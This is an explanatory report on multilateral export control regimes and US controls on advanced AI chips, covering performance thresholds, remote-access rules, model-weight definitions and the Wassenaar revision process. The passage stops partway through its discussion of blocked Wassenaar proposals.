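# Technical definitions, appeals and crisis channels in multilateral export control regimes for advanced technology

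## What a multilateral export control regime is and what it must decide

A multilateral export control regime is a group of governments that agree on which weapons, materials and technologies their companies need a licence to sell abroad. To export a listed item, a company tells its own government who will receive it and what for, and officials grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. The controls cover military goods and "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that can also help someone make or use weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, from trade sanctions, which single out a state or user in order to change its behaviour. This distinction has blurred as the United States, since 2018, has aimed a widening set of controls on advanced chips, and later quantum computers,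 at China.

Governments coordinate export controls because a control imposed by one country often fails. If a factory elsewhere makes an equivalent product, the buyer switches supplier, and the only lasting effect is a lost customer for the first country's exporter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), the US Congress has pressed for coordination for decades because it can make controls more effective and less costly, in part by ensuring that the controlled goods are not widely available from other countries. Chipmaking equipment is the standard case today, and Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Washington must rally its partners to keep such machines from China.

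### Items, parties and destinations

A government can apply export controls to items, parties or destinations. Item controls rely on a control list, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need a licence for export. Party controls rely on designation, which means putting a named company, person or body on a restricted list, such as the US Entity List. Destination controls sort countries into groups and set different licence requirements for each group.

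One sale can trigger all of these. For example, an American company that wants to sell AI processors to a data centre in Malaysia first checks the chip against the US control list, where entry 3A090 covers the most powerful data-centre chips. If the chip is covered, the company then checks the rules for the destination. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to sell advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a user or country that the licence did not allow. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports.

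Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on the buyer. If the data centre's owner is on the Entity List, the export can require a licence whatever the rules for Malaysia. Even if the buyer is not listed, the United States requires a licence for a covered chip when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the control by opening a Malaysian subsidiary.

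The same rule adds a test of end use. A Malaysian-owned data centre might lawfully buy the chips and rent them over the internet to a company in Shanghai. A seller who knows of such a plan needs a licence once the rented computing power passes a set total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The requirement also applies when the data centre changes its use after delivery.

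### From CoCom to the four regimes

Western governments first coordinated controls of this kind through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, the United States, Britain and France conceived it in 1949 to run a common embargo against the Soviet Union. It grew to 17 members and had no treaty or charter. A secretariat of about 30 people ran it from an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

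CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear technology, munitions and dual-use goods. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, describes how it worked in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022). Members could export the most sensitive items only with the unanimous consent of the others, so each government could veto its allies' sales of those items. Members also changed the rules for particular destinations as their strategy shifted. Until 1972, CoCom's rules were harsher on China than on the Soviet Union. After the US opening to China, members treated the two countries alike. By 1983, as US-Soviet tension rose, they had reclassified China as a "friendly, nonaligned country" and loosened the rules for it again.

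The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994 because they had concluded that the division between East and West no longer made sense as the basis for controls. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia, once CoCom's main target. Wassenaar members undertake to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use technology anywhere, without naming an adversary.

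They also gave up the power to stop one another's exports. NTI describes this as the absence of a veto over list revisions, which is easy to misread because Wassenaar's members still decide by consensus. Each government has regained the final say over its own export licences. In 2018, for example, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the decision belonged to the Dutch government alone. American officials could only campaign for a refusal, and they reportedly did, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 report from the South China Morning Post.

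Three other regimes work alongside Wassenaar, each covering a narrower subject. Seven supplier states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after a UN investigation found that chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War were made partly with Western chemicals and equipment. The Group of Seven industrial states created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. The membership figures below come from *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook.

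| Regime | Founded | What it covers | Participants at the end of 2023 | China a member? | Russia a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 43, including the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | No | Yes |
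| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | No | Yes |

### What members have promised

None of the four regimes rests on a treaty. According to Brockmann and Héau, the regimes' guidelines and control lists bind members politically but not legally, and each state implements them through its own law. States have a general legal duty to control this trade, under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 among other instruments, but no court can enforce the Wassenaar list against a Wassenaar member. A new entry does not bind exporters until a government copies it into national rules, which can take time. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match three of the regimes' 2025 decisions, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

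Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The rule covers changes to the lists, and Russia has used it to block new entries since its invasion of Ukraine. It also covers admissions, and China used it to stop India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. But a government that could have blocked a decision is more likely to carry it out, and the Elcano Royal Institute credits consensus with giving the guidelines more legitimacy and, in some cases, better implementation. The institute also says that consensus has caused the Nuclear Suppliers Group's updates to always lag behind the technology and the market.

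The regimes' agreed controls are also "country-agnostic", in SIPRI's phrase. Members agree on which items to control and on broad criteria for refusing a sale, but each government mostly decides for itself which companies to designate and which countries to treat with suspicion. Two members can therefore apply the same list faithfully, and one can approve a sale to a Chinese customer that the other would refuse.

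### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can get around its partners' discretion through the foreign direct product rule, whose earliest version dates from 1959. A state normally controls what leaves its own territory, but this rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under US jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of specified US-controlled technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product.

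A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American design software and American production machines can be subject to US law even if it contains no American part and travels from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. It is subject to US law if the software or machines are of the kinds the rule specifies and the rule's other conditions are met. Many such transactions need no licence, so the seller must then check whether this one does by going through the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, as in the American sale above.

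The rule comes in several versions with different triggers. One depends on the customer and applies to foreign-made goods involving certain companies on the Entity List, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its guidance page *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. Another covers advanced computing chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau kept that version's worldwide scope in November 2026 while formally scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme for AI chips from the last days of the Biden administration.

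Lawyers disagree about how far international law permits this. Defenders cite a state's right to protect its own security, while critics see an intrusion on the sovereignty of the countries where the goods are made. In practice, the US government can restrict a Taiwanese or Dutch company's sales without first persuading that company's government, so long as the company depends on American tools. That makes agreement among allies less necessary in the short run. It also leaves foreign governments with the consequences of a decision they did not make, and gives their companies a reason to find other tools.

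### The objection from outside

Countries outside the regimes have long complained that a club of rich suppliers decides what everyone else may buy, and some call the regimes a cartel. China makes the complaint most forcefully, and now accuses "certain countries" of turning the existing regimes into a new CoCom. SIPRI records that China applied in the 2000s to join the three regimes it does not belong to, and that the applications stalled over members' doubts about its proliferation record. However, a diplomatic source quoted in The Star says China never applied to Wassenaar, one of the three.

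In 2021 China took the argument to the United Nations. On 24 December the General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted, urged states to drop restrictions incompatible with their obligations, and called for control arrangements to be "transparent and open to participation by all States". Russia co-sponsored the resolution while a member of three of the four regimes.

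Support has grown since. SIPRI (2024) counted 94 votes in favour in 2022 and 105 in 2024, when Brazil voted yes just after chairing two of the regimes. The 2024 text was sharper about national measures, adding a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", but milder about the regimes, no longer asking that they be open to all. The Assembly adopted a fourth version in December 2026. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman used the occasion to condemn the abuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain".

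Some treaty language supports China's position. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all recognise a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. But none obliges a state to supply any particular technology, and all set conditions that the importing state must meet first.

The regimes' members reply that their work is a public good. Anyone can read and adopt the lists, and suppliers will sell more to a country whose controls they trust. Western governments cite studies in which countries with export controls also trade more in high technology, but this is weak evidence because countries that already trade in such goods have the most reason to adopt controls. A better reply is that the complaint has the wrong target. SIPRI reports that recent research finds that supply restrictions are one of many obstacles to technology transfer,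 and that sanctions often matter more than export controls. The American chip controls that most anger Beijing often went beyond what the regimes had agreed.

The charge of exclusion is harder to answer. Members ask other countries to apply control lists that those countries had no part in writing, but admitting every country would give each one a veto under the consensus rule. The Elcano Royal Institute dismisses universal membership as unworkable. The Australia Group works more smoothly than the other regimes because Russia and China are not members, but their absence also leaves two large suppliers outside its rules.

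### Three questions and an unequal bill

A group of states that wants to restrict advanced technology together must decide how to define the controlled items and how to update those definitions as the technology changes. It must also decide how a company or state on a restricted list can appeal its listing. Its members need a way to talk to each other and to the targeted country when a control or a technical accident sets off a crisis.

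All of this is hard because every member gains when a control works, including members that gave up nothing, while the cost falls on whoever makes the item. In 2000 William Reinsch, then the US official in charge of export administration, told a Senate hearing that Wassenaar's most advanced economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat" and had said they would go on serving it.

Lowering a performance threshold in a definition slightly may take a major market from one member's leading company without affecting another member. When a government lists a foreign company, few of its own exporters may sell to that company while many of an ally's do, so the two governments will see the case for an appeal differently. Retaliation is just as uneven. China has used controls on critical minerals to answer American measures, and it has separately aimed export restrictions at Japan and at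 European companies. A government that expects to be the next target has good reason to want a warning before an ally acts.

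## How a controlled technology is defined

A government that wants to control AI chips has to define which chips it means, clearly enough that others can apply the definition without its help. An exporter in California and a customs officer in Rotterdam should be able to read the definition and agree on whether it covers a given shipment.

### The parts of an entry

An entry's number roughly describes what it covers. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components. Software entries have a D in place of the A, and entries for technical know-how have an E. The text of the entry then names the item, the property an exporter must measure and the threshold. Technical notes explain how to measure the property, and exclusions remove some products from the entry.

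The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) includes an entry for rechargeable electric cells that has all of these parts. The property is energy density, and the threshold is 350 watt-hours per kilogram or less. The technical note defines energy density as voltage times capacity in ampere-hours, divided by mass in kilograms. A 70-gram cell with 3.6 volts and 5 ampere-hours comes to about 257, so it falls under this entry. Cells above 350 fall under a stricter one. The entry also has a second formula for cells whose maker states no capacity, and it excludes finished batteries.

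Anyone with a data sheet and a scale can apply that definition. A good definition must also cover the products that matter, leave ordinary trade alone and be hard for engineers to design around. These aims conflict. A precise number is easy to apply, but it also lets engineers design a product that falls one per cent below it. A broad phrase is harder to evade, but exporters cannot tell what it covers, and cautious ones stop selling things the government never meant to restrict.

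The first version of the AI chip entry, from October 2022, set a threshold in trillions of operations per second without defining "operation", and the industry had no consistent definition. An exporter asked whether the entry covered routers and switches, since almost any data processing could count as "bit-manipulation". The Bureau replied that it had not meant to include telecommunications equipment. The entry also covered any other item on the control list that matched its performance. One commenter estimated that this affected tens of millions of components, programs and technologies, each of which would need analysis or marking. The Bureau considered writing a guide for practitioners but decided to change the calculation itself. It also replaced the reference to any other item on the list with nine named entries.

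### The 2022 test and the chips built to pass it

The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The entry included this second condition, the interconnect test, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and a chip with a slow link is less useful in such a cluster.

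Both numbers were at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, which scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it also reduced the interconnect speed of its next chip, the H100, to make a version for China called the H800. The H800 had more than three times the computing power at which the control began, but the entry did not cover it because its interconnect speed was below the threshold.

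The H800's slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote partly to work around those links. The Bureau had already written in October 2023 that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

The Bureau therefore rewrote the entry. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law firm's guide, explains that the Bureau removed the interconnect test and made either of two measures enough for a chip to be controlled. But in the official notice, the Bureau says in answer to one comment that it has kept the transfer rate in the revised 3A090, although the thresholds it then sets out contain no such test. A transfer rate remains in 3A991.p, a less strict entry for less powerful chips.

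### TPP and performance density

The new measures are total processing performance, or TPP, and performance density. In symbols:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these steps make up most of the work in a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speeds on manufacturers' data sheets already include this factor, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input.

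Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different number format. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second speed is twice the first, but both give a TPP of about 15,800. The technical notes also exclude the higher "sparse" speeds that manufacturers advertise, which assume that the chip can skip zeros.

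Die area is the size of the piece of silicon. Only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards it, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

The 2023 entry combines the two measures in four ways, and a chip that meets any of them is controlled. Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph b covers weaker ones that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models.

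| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. On the same 814 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 2.91. Its TPP is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, so only the last row of the table could apply. The H20 exceeds that row's TPP threshold of 1,600, but its density is about nine per cent below the required 3.2.

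| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link, GB per second | Under the 2022 entry? | Under the 2023 entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The Bureau added the density test because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by ordering more, smaller chips with the same total power. Under the test, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes control only if its die is larger than 750 square millimetres (2,400 ÷ 3.2), and chipmaking machines cannot print a single die much above 850. The seller must therefore use nearly the largest die that anyone can make to produce a chip with 15 per cent of an H100's processing power, which is expensive enough to deter. But no density threshold applies below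 a TPP of 1,600, and ten small chips just under that line roughly equal one H100, though they need more wiring and electricity.

To spare ordinary trade, the Bureau excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Nvidia's best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285, so it was controlled. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers, the "4090 D", with a TPP of about 4,700. For gaming chips at or above that threshold and for the data-centre chips in paragraph b, the Bureau offered a lighter procedure in which the seller gave notice of a sale to China and officials had 25 days to object.

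### The H20 letter and the H200 rule

The H20 was weak at arithmetic, but it could read its memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. It also kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, since 3A090 no longer restricted chips for having a fast link. Memory speed matters most once a model is in use. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's stored parameters, which often takes longer than the calculations. As developers shifted more of their computing from training models to running them, a definition based on arithmetic measured less of what buyers wanted.

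In April 2025 the US government dealt with this by letter, without amending 3A090. The letter informed Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. A letter is the fastest way to close a gap in a definition, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other suppliers and allied governments learn of the new threshold from the press.

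Memory bandwidth entered the published rules in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), sets ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for "total DRAM bandwidth", the combined speed of the chip's connections to its memory. A chip under both ceilings still needs a licence for China, but officials now decide the application case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Based on their data sheets, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, while the MI325X is close to both ceilings, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

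Much of the rule is meant to make the definition hard to evade. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule, which excludes a special model for China. The applicant must explain any change to the specifications since launch. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment, and it must do so in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so the chips have to travel to the United States for testing and then leave again. Under a separate anti-avoidance note, any connection to memory that the seller has not counted as interconnect must count as memory bandwidth.

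Other conditions have little to do with the chip's capabilities. For each product, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American order. The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, and must not grant access to any military users among them. The Federal Register notice estimates that all this will bring in 100 more licence applications a year.

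The Bureau's summary of its November 2026 rule lists no change to this policy. So in December 2026, how the United States treats a chip for a buyer in China depends on the 2023 thresholds and the January ceilings. Below the thresholds, 3A090 does not apply, though a letter may still impose controls. Between the thresholds and the ceilings, the exporter can get a case-by-case review if it meets the conditions and ships from the United States. Above the ceilings, officials presume denial.

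In December 2024 the Bureau also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, in a new paragraph, 3A090.c (Holland & Knight, 2024). A month later it turned to chip factories, which make chips to other companies' designs and may not know the finished product's TPP. In 2024 analysts had found dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to help factories and packaging companies comply. It requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless the factory has an accepted way of showing otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows those ways, depending on where the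 chip's designer or its parent company is based. The threshold is unchanged, but factories now bear more of the burden of proving which side of it a chip falls on.

### Intrusion software: when the tool is the same on both sides

In December 2013, the Wassenaar members agreed to control the trade in spyware after reporters found European companies selling it to governments that used it against dissidents. The members tried to define spyware even though, unlike a chip, it has no useful numerical measure such as speed.

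The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

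This careful wording described the spyware business fairly well, but it also described a good part of computer security. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher writes a small program that exploits it, and such a program is designed to defeat a protective measure and run instructions supplied from outside. Companies that test their clients' defences use systems that generate and deliver these programs. When the United States proposed its version of the entry in May 2015, the Bureau received more than 260 comments, and many security researchers warned that they would need a licence to tell a foreign software company about a flaw in its own product. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year, citing the legal complexity of the new controls.

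The United States did not adopt its proposal. It took the issue back to Wassenaar, with security researchers advising its delegation. In December 2017 the members replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which is closer to what a spyware operator does and further from what ordinary testing tools do. They also exempted the exchange of technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The "command and control" wording appears in entry 4A005 of the US list, as the Bureau published it in 2023.

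These exemptions depend on why people share something. The members had found no technical property that separated an attacker's exploit from a defender's, so they wrote the defender's purpose into the text. That helped, but the outcome of some cases now depends on the purpose an exporter claims. The revision took four years, and the United States did not bring the entries into force until 2022.

### Model weights: a threshold nobody can read off the product

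In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to define a controlled AI model in its AI Diffusion Rule, which also set security requirements for storing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The definition applied to a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Weights fit in an ordinary computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Entry 4E091 covered them if the developer had not published them and had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

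The entry had to exclude published weights, since a licence requirement cannot restrict a file that anyone may download. But this meant that coverage depended on the owner's business decision as well as on how powerful the model was. A company could remove a model from the control by publishing its weights, which made them available to everyone, including the countries the control was aimed at.

The training-compute threshold was hard to verify. A customs officer can test a chip but can't reliably tell from a file of model weights how many operations were used in training, so the developer's records are the only evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that similar thresholds in European and American law all rest on figures that developers report themselves. No government has an independent technical means of checking them. A developer can also stay under such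 a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by fine-tuning an existing model.

A fixed threshold for training compute also becomes outdated as models grow. The EU's AI Act, which sets duties for developers and does not restrict exports, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which is tenfold growth in about twenty months. At that rate, a threshold that covers only one or two frontier models would soon cover many ordinary ones. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, below the threshold.

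4E091 was never tested in practice because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The entry remained in the regulations until the Bureau removed it in November 2026.

### Remote use: when nothing crosses a border

Control list entries are written for items that move. A company in Shanghai that rents time on chips in Malaysia sends in data and gets back results, possibly including a trained model, but it receives no chip. According to the law firm Wiley's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

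By 2023 the Bureau was citing credible reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers for ideas about regulation. It issued a rule three years later. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. An executive order made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.

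The definition still covers the chip but adds a test of how it will be used. The seller needs a licence if a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster add that the figure counts computing power across "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

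Twelve million equals about 760 H100s, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, so a customer just under the American limit could have repeated the work in about five months, where DeepSeek needed less than two. The same customer would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for model weights, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The limit therefore restricts the largest training runs but still allows a good deal of useful work. A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Ansari points to this weakness in any scheme that relies on providers to check their own customers, because no single provider sees the customer's total.

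The Bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption spares much ordinary business, but it requires data centres to know what their customers' chips are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise one kind of work as another. Distinguishing two kinds of AI work is also harder than distinguishing AI from other computing.

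A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau's power is over exports, and a data centre that keeps renting out chips it already owns may not be exporting anything, but the Bureau can refuse it the next shipment. Morrison Foerster describe the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable". The rule is in force, but the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

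The licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries with a high risk of diversion is cruder, since it depends only on the address and the nationality of the parent company. An honest Malaysian company therefore needs a licence because others in Malaysia might divert the technology. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system.

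### Performance, purpose or customer

These cases use three kinds of test, often within one entry. A performance test is the easiest to apply, because it treats every seller alike and a laboratory can settle disputes. But it covers only the properties its drafters thought of. Interconnect speed was part of the definition in 2022 but was removed in 2023, and memory bandwidth was absent until the H20 showed that it mattered. A performance test also applies to each chip separately, although the computing power that worries governments comes from thousands of chips working together.

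A test of intended use is closer to Washington's concern, which is weapons design and mass surveillance, not a Chinese hospital reading scans. But the same chip can be used for all of these, and the seller usually has only the buyer's word about which is intended. The Bureau argues that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology into military programmes, has made purely civil sales much harder to identify. Even whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" depends partly on how the company advertises it.

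Tests of the end user are hard to evade by redesigning a chip, since a new chip does not change who is buying it. A buyer might instead set up a new company, so the American rules look to the ultimate parent. This works when ownership is visible, but it does not catch a front company with no traceable owner or a customer who buys in good faith and resells the chips a year later. Ansari points out that chip controls depend on someone being able to check the end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from getting the same computing power another way, and that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

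So it is sensible to combine the tests, as the United States has done, but this makes the rules complex. One commenter in 2023 thought that only a small group of experts could fully understand the chip rules, and that many companies would either break them unknowingly or stop legitimate trade to be safe. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the text. Since then, the rules have expanded to include a second set of performance limits, a sales quota and a test for rented computing power.

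### Why governments disagree about the number

Even states that share a goal find it hard to agree on a threshold, because any threshold restricts some company's product. The January 2026 ceilings show this within a single country. A TPP limit of 20,000 instead of 21,000 would have seemed just as reasonable, but it would have admitted Nvidia's H200 and excluded AMD's MI325X. Between allies, the excluded company's government will ask why the limit could not be slightly higher.

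The reasons for a particular threshold are often secret. Chip companies asked the Bureau to publish its policy reasons for the controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its industry advisers. The Bureau replied that it tries to share the background with those advisers, particularly in closed sessions. It also used information from the intelligence community when it rewrote 3A090. Foreign governments that are not in those sessions have to take a figure such as 5.92 on trust. The problem is worse in Wassenaar, because Russia is a member and would receive any explanation given to all members. To justify a number fully, a government may have to reveal which weapon it fears and how much it knows about the other side's progress.

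The thresholds must be public so that exporters can comply with them. This also lets chip designers build products that fall below them, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Governments may also disagree about what the definition is for. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips with built-in compliance checks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that an international body would eventually have to decide which chips are relevant to AI. They think technical thresholds will always be imperfect but can still work, partly because their target is the most powerful models, which take so many chips to train that a few chips outside the system do little harm. A government worried about missiles will find this less reassuring. One commenter told the Bureau that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which American controls barely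 affect. The Bureau agreed that this was true of some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. Two allies could accept both statements and still want thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

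## How control lists are revised, and what states do when consensus fails

Wassenaar Arrangement members revise their control lists once a year, and every change needs the consent of all 42 governments, including Russia's. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western members have repeatedly failed to get new technologies onto the lists. Many have put the blocked entries into their own law. The United States has also formed a looser group of partners outside the regime, and Congress is considering a bill that would apply American rules to the companies of allies that do not adopt similar controls.

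### A year of revision

A revision starts when one government drafts a new entry or a change to an old one, usually with help from engineers and companies at home, and circulates it to the other members, typically early in the year. Technical delegates then argue in the Experts Group over which property to measure, where to set the threshold and which ordinary products to exclude. The group usually meets in several rounds between spring and autumn. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the Netherlands is chairing it for a second year in 2026. ASML's home government therefore chairs the group that would debate any new definition of a chipmaking machine.

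The Experts Group also works by consensus. If a delegation objects, the sponsor can rewrite the proposal, withdraw it or bring it back the following year. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late-2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The delegates send the texts they agree on to the plenary, which meets in Vienna for two days each December and makes the formal decision. Each government then has to copy the new entries into its own law. In the EU this takes most of a year. The European Commission published its September 2026 list nine months after the plenary that approved the changes. Once the Commission publishes a list, the European Parliament and the member governments have two months to object.

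A proposal circulated in January 2025 and accepted by every member at the first attempt would therefore apply to German exporters in about November 2026, 22 months later. If members argued over it in Vienna for three years, it would take almost four years. That pace is tolerable for parachutes, but even if nobody objected, a threshold based on the computing power used to train today's AI models would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

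### What Russia has blocked, and what still passed

Wassenaar members do not publish failed proposals or say who blocked them. Export control specialists Wolf and Weinstein wrote in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023) that the December 2022 plenary, the first after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, had failed to agree on the significant proposals from allied members. SIPRI's 2025 survey, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, attributes the failure of several proposed additions to the control lists to a Russian veto.

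Neither source names the blocked items. The best evidence of what they were is what allied governments soon added to their own lists: quantum computers, equipment and know-how for making advanced chips, and some kinds of industrial 3D printing. SIPRI supports this inference, reporting that the EU and a growing number of states were adopting controls on items that members had proposed and discussed within Wassenaar.

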